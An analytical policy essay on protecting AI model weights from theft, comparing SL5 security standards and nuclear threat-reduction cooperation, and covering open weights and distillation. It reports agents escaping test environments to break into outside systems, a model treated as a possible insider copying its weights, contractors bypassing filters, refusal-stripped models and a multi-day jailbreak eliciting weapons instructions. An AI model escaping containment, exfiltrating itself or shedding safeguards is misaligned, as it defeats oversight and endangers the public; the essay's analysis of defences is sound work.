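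Some parts of SL5 take much longer than six months to prepare. The first draft of the task force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), deals almost entirely with these parts and covers three main sources of delay: buildings, chips and people.

The buildings should follow the US government's rules for rooms where it handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that blocks sound and radio signals, and staff enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. A developer can't easily add such a shell to a data centre that is already full of running machines.

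Chips need protection of their own because a model's weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while the model computes. The standard calls for chips that keep the weights from the rest of the computer, run only approved programs and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips do not meet the standard, and their makers do not promise protection against physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company has to persuade its chip supplier to add them while the supplier is still designing the chip.

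The draft sets out five tiers of staff vetting. Only people in the top tier may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The base standard on which the draft builds advises rotating such duties, which makes it harder for a thief to arrange to work with an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough against a foreign intelligence service, because it cannot do what a government does when it grants a security clearance. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study, suggests exceptions to employment law like those for the American nuclear industry.

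The weights would sit in what the draft calls weight enclaves, each in one building and cut off from the rest of the company's secure network. That network would have no outside connection, so a model protected this way could not answer the public. The task force accepts this because it has in mind a company that uses its best model mainly to do AI research. The restriction would be severe for a company that depends on selling access. RAND thought that serving customers from an SL5 site would need further research and specially designed hardware.

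The separation could also rule out training a single model at several sites at once, though the draft leaves this question open. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. OpenAI did a simpler version of this when it delivered o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive defence in the standard builds on limits some developers already place on data leaving their servers. A company puts a device on the connection out of the enclave that physically can't pass more than a fixed amount of data a second, so even an intruder who defeats every other defence can't send the file out any faster than that.

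Transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days.

| Speed of the connection | 0.5 TB file | 1 TB file | 5 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 93 days | 463 days |

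Like the delay that barriers provide at a nuclear site, this delay helps only if somebody notices the theft. A monthly check of the total data sent would find a steady leak of the 1 TB file when about a third of it had gone. A guard force that responds in minutes would have ample time to stop a 93-day leak, but the delay would give no protection if the monitor had been out of order for six months.

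A research staff can still read what the model writes through such a narrow connection, since one megabit a second carries 125,000 characters of plain text, or about 40 pages. But a company that sends the public a billion replies a day at four kilobytes each sends 4 terabytes, an average of 370 megabits a second, and a stolen one-terabyte file would equal a quarter of one day's traffic. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and the cap works only if this is true. Otherwise, the company needs other controls.

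The size of the file is also uncertain. Companies rarely publish it, and RAND's figure of terabytes for GPT-4 rests on outside estimates. Thieves might accept a compressed and somewhat worse copy, so a careful company would base its cap on the smallest version that would still be dangerous. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. They may have had different models in mind, since the arithmetic supports the first view for an internal research model and the second for a public chatbot.

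### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times has reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Two unnamed sources alone would be thin evidence for a precise grade, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

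When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says one aim of these protections is to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. Despite the similar names, Anthropic's levels and RAND's are separate scales. According to Gupta's summary, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The report added that the company did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

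The admission about insiders matters more for this comparison. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and insiders took the uranium from Podolsk and Murmansk. "Sophisticated" may mean someone more capable than RAND's disgruntled employee, perhaps a trained agent, so the statement doesn't prove that Anthropic is below SL3. But it does show that the company has not ruled out theft by insiders, the method that worked best against nuclear sites.

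Outside staff are part of the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at firms that label data for it had used a flaw to access its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. The protections on the weights held or nobody tested them, but the controls on using the model failed because of people Anthropic had not hired.

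Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders obtained one of the most capable models of its time and nobody could get it back. The first was a model that Meta had shared with researchers, which appeared online in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Both apparently leaked through people with legitimate access. As with uranium, the known cases are a poor guide to the total. Officials told RAND's researchers that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a company may not notice that its weights have been copied, because it still has its own file.

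Commercial pressure works against better protection. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals its model, and that it falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially help someone cause mass deaths, a level below the one RAND matches to terrorist organisations. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* makes a similar point about the pace of development, and notes that Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its safety commitments earlier in 2026.

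According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has since described plans for "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers, to be in place by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. It also plans to log all critical development work and analyse the logs for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. In the August report, the protection of its weights was still at ASL-3.

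AI systems belong on that list because a model, unlike uranium, can act. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, describes the renewed calls for regulation that followed. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems without permission to a misconfigured outside test environment. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which nobody noticed until the events at OpenAI prompted the search. None of these models is known to have copied its own weights out. But Thiergart and colleagues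 class a model that might try as a kind of insider, and the draft so far has no measures aimed specifically at it. The cap on outgoing data would slow such a model as much as a human thief.

### Proof against terrorists or against states

Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against terrorists and insiders but do not ask for protection against a superpower's spies. This corresponds to SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels. The SL5 Task Force and Nevo think companies should prepare for SL5, the highest level.

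SL3 is a more practical target than SL5. Nevo expects a full-scale SL5 data centre to need tens of billions of dollars. Rosen says the isolation, restricted supply chains and small number of people with access would also slow model development. Even with these measures, some specialists doubt that the data centre would be secure. If the leading companies are at or just below SL3, an extra dollar probably does more against terrorists when spent on completing that level than on pursuing SL5.

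Hendrycks and colleagues have a further reason not to call for sites that even the best foreign agency could not enter, because their plan for deterrence among the great powers depends on sabotage remaining possible. Such a site would also be harder to sabotage, and a rival might see its construction as the start of a bid for AI dominance.

Fear of China isn't the only reason to go beyond SL3. A state that stole a model might store it less securely than the developer did, and someone else could then steal it from that state. RAND's examples include breaches at American intelligence agencies. In one, unknown thieves obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and published them, and in 2017 somebody used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry malware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The American government blames the attack on North Korea, the kind of small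 pariah state that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weapons away from. SL3 at the developer would not prevent a loss of this kind. But such a loss takes two failures, first at the developer and then at the agency that robbed it, so it is less likely than a direct theft from a company with weak security.

An attacker's grade can also change. Nevo expects AI to strengthen weaker adversaries, and Claude Mythos Preview could already find unknown flaws in software, an ability that RAND's scale associates mainly with better-resourced attackers. A terrorist group with such a model might perform a grade above its budget. Stopping terrorists would then require SL4, and the industry is further from SL4 than from SL3. Anthropic seems to be moving towards this view. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and thezvi, in *Anthropic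 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company urges developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

US officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break some of the encryption now in use, and the National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. This new worry matters more for state secrets than for weights. Thieves might one day decrypt a stolen copy of a model, but if that takes five years and the cost of training an equivalent falls as fast as most estimates suggest, many people will already be able to match the model by then.

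Much of the disagreement is about timing. Only eight of RAND's 38 attack routes are likely to be open to states and closed to everyone weaker, so most of the work for SL3 also counts towards SL5. RAND advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years and that they may need soon, such as buildings and chips. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, which could serve as an emergency store for a model found to be dangerous after training. He would have the government own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Y-12 has a similar arrangement, and the break-in there is a reason to make one body responsible for both the guards and the cameras.

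## Helping other countries and companies protect theirs

Most of the bomb material that worried American officials in the 1990s belonged to other governments, so Washington could improve the material's protection only if those governments agreed. AI poses a similar problem. The US government does not own the leading companies' models, and terrorists who stole a model from a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris would be as dangerous to Americans as terrorists who stole one in San Francisco.

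### The law and the money

The 1991 law provided no new money but let the Defense Department use $400 million of its own budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, move and store them safely, and set up safeguards against their spread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, which condemned the programme as a wasteful and dangerous illusion. Supporters presented the spending as self-protection. William Perry, who ran the Defense Department in the mid-1990s, called it "defense by other means".

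Russia received the aid mostly as goods and services rather than cash. The Pentagon began with items such as armoured blankets and containers for moving warheads, and later paid contractors to cut up missiles and build a large store for plutonium in the Urals. The law favoured American suppliers where feasible. This helped to maintain support in Congress, but it annoyed Russian officials, who saw much of the aid go to American companies.

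From fiscal year 1997 the Energy and State departments had their own budgets for the work. Congress gave the Energy Department about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear material, or roughly $290 million a year. Other countries joined in 2002, when the Group of Eight leaders agreed that the United States would spend $10 billion over ten years and the other members, including Russia, would together spend up to another $10 billion. Spending under this Global Partnership eventually reached $21 billion. Each donor chose its own projects, and Issues in Science and Technology reported that the early foreign contributions went largely to work such as dismantling old submarines, which did little to prevent nuclear terrorism.

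### Access and liability

An "umbrella agreement" signed in 1992 set the legal terms for the American work in Russia. It gave American officials the right to visit sites, exempted the aid from Russian taxes, and protected American contractors from liability. These terms were reasonable from Washington's point of view, but Russian officials came to resent them.

The Pentagon's contracting rules require it to check that recipients use American equipment for its intended purpose. This is easy when the equipment is for destroying missiles, because an inspector can watch workers cut one in half. But an inspector at a warhead store would learn where the doors and guard posts are. Bunn thought that some of Russia's secrecy about such buildings was excessive, since terrorists with a stolen bomb were a greater threat to Russia than Americans who knew a few more secrets. He also thought some American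 demands were unreasonable, because the United States would not have let Russian experts into its own comparable sites.

The dispute left dozens of sets of security equipment for Russian warhead stores in warehouses for more than four years, while the two governments argued over who would pay about $50 million to install them and how much the Americans could see if they paid.

Liability caused just as much trouble. If an American welder started a fire in a plutonium building, the damage could far exceed the value of his employer's contract, so no company would send him without legal protection. The United States wanted Russia to bear all liability, even if an American caused the accident on purpose. A US official told Arms Control Today in 2006 that this was only a Russian "interpretation" of the umbrella agreement, but Bunn had described the United States as taking the same position on two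 related agreements. The Bush administration let both agreements expire instead of compromising, which delayed the destruction of thousands of bombs' worth of plutonium by more than two years.

### Removing uranium and buying it

The programme's best-known success avoided most of these problems by taking the material away. Moscow had told even the local authorities nothing about the Ulba metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. After independence, officials there entered the plant and found uranium left over from the naval reactor programme. The government soon realised, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that it could not look after the uranium properly, and it agreed to let the Americans remove it.

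Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2014) describe the operation, which the Americans called Project Sapphire. From 14 October to 11 November 1994, a team of 31 worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, repacking the uranium into 448 shipping containers. Two military transport aircraft then flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it to Y-12 in Tennessee. The uranium weighed about 600 kilograms (NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581) and was about 90 percent U-235. *International Safeguarding Sapphire Materials* (1996) explains that the United States then offered to put the uranium under IAEA safeguards to show that it would dilute the material and not keep it for weapons.

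The purchase of Russian uranium was almost a thousand times larger. In January 1994 the two governments signed a contract for Russia to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sell it over 20 years as power-station fuel. Mixing one kilogram at 90 percent U-235 with 28 kilograms at 1.5 percent gives 29 kilograms at about 4.5 percent, which can fuel a reactor but is useless in a bomb. Turning it back into bomb material would require an enrichment plant.

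American buyers paid for the fuel, so the arrangement had no net cost to US taxpayers. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, complained that the United States was exploiting his country's weakness and that the battle for uranium markets had become "a genuine hot war", but he signed. About 225 of the 500 tonnes had gone by the start of Bush's second term, when the fuel was producing half of America's nuclear electricity, or about a tenth of its total electricity. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. At 90 percent enrichment, 500 tonnes contains 450 tonnes of U-235, or 18,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

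Removal also worked for civilian research reactors. Operators gave up their highly enriched fuel, which usually went back to the United States or Russia, and either received low-enriched fuel or shut the reactor down. President Obama made this a priority in 2009, with a goal of securing all vulnerable material in four years, and brought national leaders together for summits in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The agreements were voluntary, but leaders were expected to announce something specific. At the last summit Obama said that 14 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, since the removals had begun years earlier, but the summits gave officials a deadline.

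### How the work in Russia ended

As late as 2005, Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to speed up the security work. By 2012 Russia could pay for the work alone, and its officials no longer wanted foreigners at secret sites on terms written when the country was nearly bankrupt. The United States proposed extending the umbrella agreement with few changes. In October 2012 Russia signalled that it would not extend it, and the agreement expired on 17 June 2013.

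The two governments moved part of the work to a different agreement, which already covered European aid. Russia's defence ministry refused to take part, so cooperation on warheads stopped. American officials expected work with Rosatom, the state nuclear company, to continue. But in December 2014, Russian officials told them in Moscow that Rosatom would accept no more help protecting nuclear material, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015).

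Russia's seizure of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine had damaged relations that year, and Congress was losing interest too. The House had tried to block the funds while Russian forces occupied parts of Ukraine, and the final law for 2015 set 2018 as the end date for work on Russian nuclear material. But the umbrella agreement had expired eight months before Russia moved into Crimea. The help would probably have shrunk even without the war, because Russia no longer needed the money and still disliked the terms.

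### The material since then

Nobody outside Russia can say with much confidence how well the sites have been guarded since 2014. Experts interviewed for a 2020 GAO review, summarised by HSToday, thought Russian sites had likely kept up their protection against outsiders but were unlikely to be adequately protected against insiders. They also doubted that Russian funding had made up for the lost American money. These are informed opinions, not inspection findings, but the concern about insiders is well founded because insiders were the thieves in nearly all the known cases. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that oversight of Russia's nuclear waste sites and sunken submarines is declining and that the war has made foreign cooperation politically impossible, but this is only indirect evidence about bomb material.

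The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, publishes an index of nuclear security conditions. In the September 2026 edition, Russia scored 47 out of 100, down 7 points from the previous edition, according to SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a South Korean news report. The United States fell 10 points to 66, the largest drop NTI had recorded for any country. NTI blamed the drop mainly on political interference with the American nuclear regulator. North Korea ranked last of 22 countries, with 25. The index relies on public information, so it measures laws and institutions better than it predicts how well a particular storeroom would resist theft.

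NTI estimates that Russia has also produced about 4,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons. That is far less than the 500 tonnes Russia sold, but its stock is now growing instead of shrinking. On its website, NTI says the countries most responsible for nuclear security are retreating while the risks grow, though other governments are taking on more of the work.

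In 1994 the Americans needed 31 people and Kazakhstan's permission to remove uranium from Ulba. Events in Iran in 2026 show what happens without cooperation. In March, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the head of the IAEA said that just over 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around five weapons, was probably underground at Isfahan. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026) collects news reports that President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize it and that officials feared Iran had already moved it. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has since offered to store the uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal.

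### Why the owners agreed

Help worked best when the owner was also afraid of theft. Kazakhstan knew it could not protect the uranium and did not want to keep it. Russian officials were less worried. Bunn wrote that many considered nuclear terrorism far-fetched, even though the gunmen who seized a Moscow theatre in 2002 had reportedly considered attacking a nuclear institute in the city instead. He argued that Putin would not put enough of Russia's own money into security until Putin saw the danger as Russia's problem. Equipment that a site's managers think unnecessary tends to fall into disrepair once the donor leaves, a worry the Arms Control Association raised after the 2013 lapse.

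The owner also has to need what the helper offers. A government that cannot pay the staff of its weapons laboratories will accept conditions that a richer one rejects, which explains much of the difference between 1992 and 2012.

Owners also need to have little to lose by accepting help. Kazakhstan gave up uranium it had no use for, and Russia sold a surplus. Pakistan had more to lose. *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (Bunn, 2009) explained that Pakistan feared the United States might try to seize its weapons, so it did not let American experts visit its nuclear sites or even know where they were. Americans could only offer general advice and help with buying equipment, which Pakistani officials suspected of containing listening devices. Pakistan was also afraid of terrorists and accepted some money, but its fear of the United States limited what the help could achieve.

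### Helping a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for urging Beijing to guard its chips, and their argument extends to Chinese models. If a group stole a Chinese model and used it to help design a pathogen, the disease could spread in both China and the United States. Beijing has its own reasons to fear armed groups and uncontrolled software, so it plausibly shares Washington's fear of terrorists.

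In Washington, however, discussion of AI security is mostly about theft by China. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, for example, starts from the estimate that Chinese AI is only seven to ten months behind and treats security as a way to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American security advice was also meant to preserve that lead.

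American help could also reduce what American spies can learn. Most ways to steal weights are open to attackers other than states, so a Chinese company that protected itself against terrorists would close many of the routes a US intelligence agency might use. Sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to remain possible, would also become harder. The United States gave up much less by helping Russia secure its storerooms, because it had no need to steal Russian plutonium.

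China, in turn, would worry that American experts who visited a laboratory to advise on security would learn how it stores its models and which weaknesses remain. It would also be suspicious of equipment offered as help, as Pakistan was. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them, which Nvidia denied. If American law requires location checks in exported chips, that suspicion will be harder to dispel, because the chips will report where they are.

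Money would not overcome these objections, since China's leading AI companies can afford security. They want advanced chips, so Washington could sell them chips on condition that they met a security standard, much as it paid for uranium on condition that Russia diluted it. But Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy even the H200, and it may be even less willing to accept chips that come with inspections.

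Some help needs no access. RAND's list of attack routes and protective measures is public, so a Chinese company can use it without asking anyone. Governments can also warn each other about a particular criminal group or a stolen file. Reaching a commitment that each side can check is harder. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing technology to verify AI agreements between parties that do not trust each other. A pilot project in the nuclear programme set a modest precedent by confirming how Russia spent American money without revealing Russian secrets. But Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain bargaining power. That lead may persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese officials that any agreement would lock in their disadvantage.

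The dialogue that the United States and China announced in late September 2026 (a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to the American side, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in China's statement) is a limited step. According to Axios and Reuters, it consists of a channel for AI incidents and further talks, the next due by November. The channel would be useful after a theft, especially if the other government noticed it first. It does not by itself give either side access to the other's laboratories or commit anyone to a standard of protection. Any such standard would also have to deal with Chinese developers who publish their weights.

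### Helping companies at home

American companies share more of Washington's fears than Beijing does, but their interests still differ from the government's. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, start from the principle that security at the leading laboratories is a national security responsibility and not a private business decision. This principle has a good economic case, since a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. It goes further than Nunn–Lugar, in which the United States claimed an interest in Russian storerooms but never responsibility for them.

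The largest companies do not lack money. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter than the Energy Department spent on foreign nuclear material in 22 years. A subsidy on the scale of the nuclear programme would make little difference except to smaller developers, universities and the companies that host models for others.

The government has resources that companies can't easily buy. It can vet staff for security clearances and lend skilled teams to test a company's systems by attacking them, and its intelligence agencies know of attacks that have never become public. IAPS (2025) recommended that the government use its special capabilities and legal powers against model theft and supply chain tampering. This help matches the weaknesses that RAND and the SL5 Task Force describe, especially in vetting employees.

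Test attacks would raise some of the questions that slowed the work in Russia. A government tester might interrupt an expensive training run or see customers' data, so the two sides would need to settle liability beforehand. They would also have to decide who keeps the results, because a government file of unrepaired weaknesses at every AI company would be valuable to a foreign spy. The company could keep the detailed findings and only confirm to the government that it had fixed the serious weaknesses. The programme in Russia improved security considerably even though Russian law prevented Russian experts from giving Americans their assessments of remaining weaknesses.

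Companies have more reason to fear losing control. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. In May, he had dropped a near-identical order with a 90-day window hours before he was due to sign it, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected that it would slow American companies down. In the week he signed the June order, Trump also said his team would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government.

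Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the US government to take more control of AI regardless of what critics think. He accepts that the security risks are real but worries that officials will hand the technology to intelligence agencies or political appointees. This matters for security help because a company that expects its advisers to become its supervisors has a reason to show them as little as possible. Russia reacted similarly to American visitors.

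Separating security work from release decisions would help, since a team that tests locks and vets staff does not need a say in which models the company may release. The boundary is currently unclear. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration has not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. If the framework restricted such testing, it would weaken one of the few working examples of cross-border help.

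The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding of the companies. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it included commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor is the closest equivalent so far to the American visits to Russian sites. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, whereas the umbrella agreement was binding and came with money that Washington could withhold. The accord may still make neglect more embarrassing for a company that signed.

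AI laboratories have also sought protection from antitrust law so that they can share security information. Under American law, competitors that exchange sensitive information risk being sued for collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of technical information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption would probably cover a warning about a newly discovered software flaw, but it might not cover a warning that a contractor, who may be working for several developers, had tried to copy files. Congress also set the law to expire after ten years, so companies can't assume it will remain in force.

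An agreement on minimum protections would be more valuable than shared warnings but harder to reconcile with antitrust law. With a common standard, no company would fall behind its competitors by spending more on security. But rivals would be agreeing to raise their costs, and critics would fear that they might use the same meetings to discuss prices or release dates. A narrow antitrust exemption, covering only incidents and security standards and requiring a government official to be present, would reduce that danger. Congress could instead write the standard into law, which would avoid the antitrust problem and also bind companies that didn't want to join.

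### Which parts carry over

| Part of the nuclear programme | Closest AI counterpart | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for guards, locks and alarms | Grants for secure buildings and hardware | Useful for smaller developers and hosts, little needed at the largest |
| Advice and training | Test attacks, staff vetting, warnings about attackers | Good at home and among allies |
| Help with export controls | Help for countries that license and track chips | Good |
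| Visits to check the work | Independent audits | Good at home if the law requires them, poor with China |
| Removing material from weak sites | Moving a model to a better-protected site | Limited to models nobody has copied |
| Buying and diluting uranium | None for weights | Poor |

Export controls are the closest match because chips, like uranium, are physical objects that cross borders. The State Department has long helped other governments license sensitive goods and catch smugglers, and it scores each country's system on a 419-point survey to see where more help would be most useful. The same kind of help could go to customs and licensing officials in Malaysia or Thailand. Accepting it would not require these countries to open secret sites, though their governments might resist if enforcement drove away data-centre investment.

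A counterpart to Project Sapphire could help in a few cases. Suppose a university or a small company trained a model that turned out to be dangerous, and knew it could not protect the file. It could hand the model to a better-guarded laboratory, as Kazakhstan handed over its uranium, and erase its own copies. But the transfer would be much less useful than the airlift, because nobody could prove that every copy had gone, and a team that knew how it had trained the model might be able to train it again.

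Buying up dangerous weights would not work. When Russia sold uranium, it had less left for thieves to steal, but a developer that sold its weights could keep a copy. A government might pay a company not to publish a model, but it would have to pay again for the next one, and other developers would have a reason to threaten to publish theirs.

The summits suggest that international pressure is better used to get specific promises. A government could announce that a particular reactor no longer held highly enriched uranium, and inspectors could confirm it. The best AI promises would be as concrete, such as cutting the number of sites that hold a model's weights from ten to three, or having an outside team try to steal the weights before a set date. Inspectors could check either more easily than a general promise to take security seriously.

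## Published weights and copying through queries

Guards, vetted staff and test attacks protect a model only if its owner wants to keep the weights private, but several developers post the weights of capable models on the internet, where anyone can download them. No nuclear state has made highly enriched uranium available to anyone who wants it. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied it to research reactors in other countries, but they knew who had received it, and operators later sent much of it back.

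Even an owner who keeps the weights private can lose part of what makes them valuable. Someone can ask the model millions of questions, as an ordinary customer would, and train another model on the answers.

### Why nobody can take back a published model

A developer publishes weights by uploading the file to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Every copy works without the original, so removing the file from the site stops new downloads there but leaves the copies on other people's machines. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include companies that favour publishing, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

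Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and form the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Downloads overstate the number of holders, because one user can fetch the same file many times. Even if only one download in a thousand went to a separate holder, a million people or organisations would have a copy, compared with the hundreds of buildings on Bunn's list of places to guard.

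A government can still withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, and Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Such a letter could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in mid-June. US government testers judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

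Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards. A hosted model refuses dangerous requests partly because of its training and partly because of filters on the developer's servers. The published file doesn't include the filters, and anyone who downloads it can train the refusals out, as the Centre for Future Generations warned. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says every open-weight model has a version without its refusals. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for such versions, though many are probably variants of the same few.

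Over a week of conversation, Mindgard also got Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to ignore its restrictions. Mindgard says the model then offered instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. That doesn't prove that the instructions would work, and Mindgard makes its money by protecting companies from failures like this.

People also get closed models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, but the developer can respond. Anthropic found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model would not have seen the conversations.

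### How far published models trail

Open-weight models take four to eight months to match the best closed ones, according to most recent estimates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, as National Law Review reports. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is about six months older. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the lag for open-weight models in general is about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, and another estimate, for Chinese models, is about six and a half months.

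Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about four months later, in mid-June. The six-month figure fits better if one counts until CAISI's judgement in July. The same pair of models can therefore support either CAISI's figure or one close to Epoch AI's.

The choice of test affects the measured lag more. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard. National Law Review reports that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on that leaderboard. The lag there was zero, but Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tuning models to well-known tests also makes the lag look shorter.

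How far open-weight models trail the frontier also depends on whether "frontier" means the best model anyone can use or the best one that exists. Because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, comparing open-weight models only with those on general sale understates how far they trail the best existing model.

None of these estimates measures how much a model would help someone planning mass killing, which is the ability that matters most here. The British figure for cyber tasks comes closest. For a malicious user, the lag may be shorter than estimated, because a frontier model that refuses to help is less useful than a somewhat weaker one that complies. How much this lag reduces the value of guarding the frontier models depends on how long a group would otherwise have had to wait.

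Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also estimates a lag of about six months, and suggests that it has held for several years and will probably continue. National Law Review describes it as narrowing at the top. One reason to expect the lag to persist is that followers learn partly from the leaders' models, which must exist first.

### Copying a model by questioning it

This way of learning is usually called distillation. The copier sends many prompts to a strong model and saves each prompt with its answer, then trains a weaker model to produce the same answers. The training method is the same one used for the strong model, which is to predict text and adjust the weights. Answers that include the strong model's intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

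Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had done this to their models. According to Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a case involving 100,000 queries.

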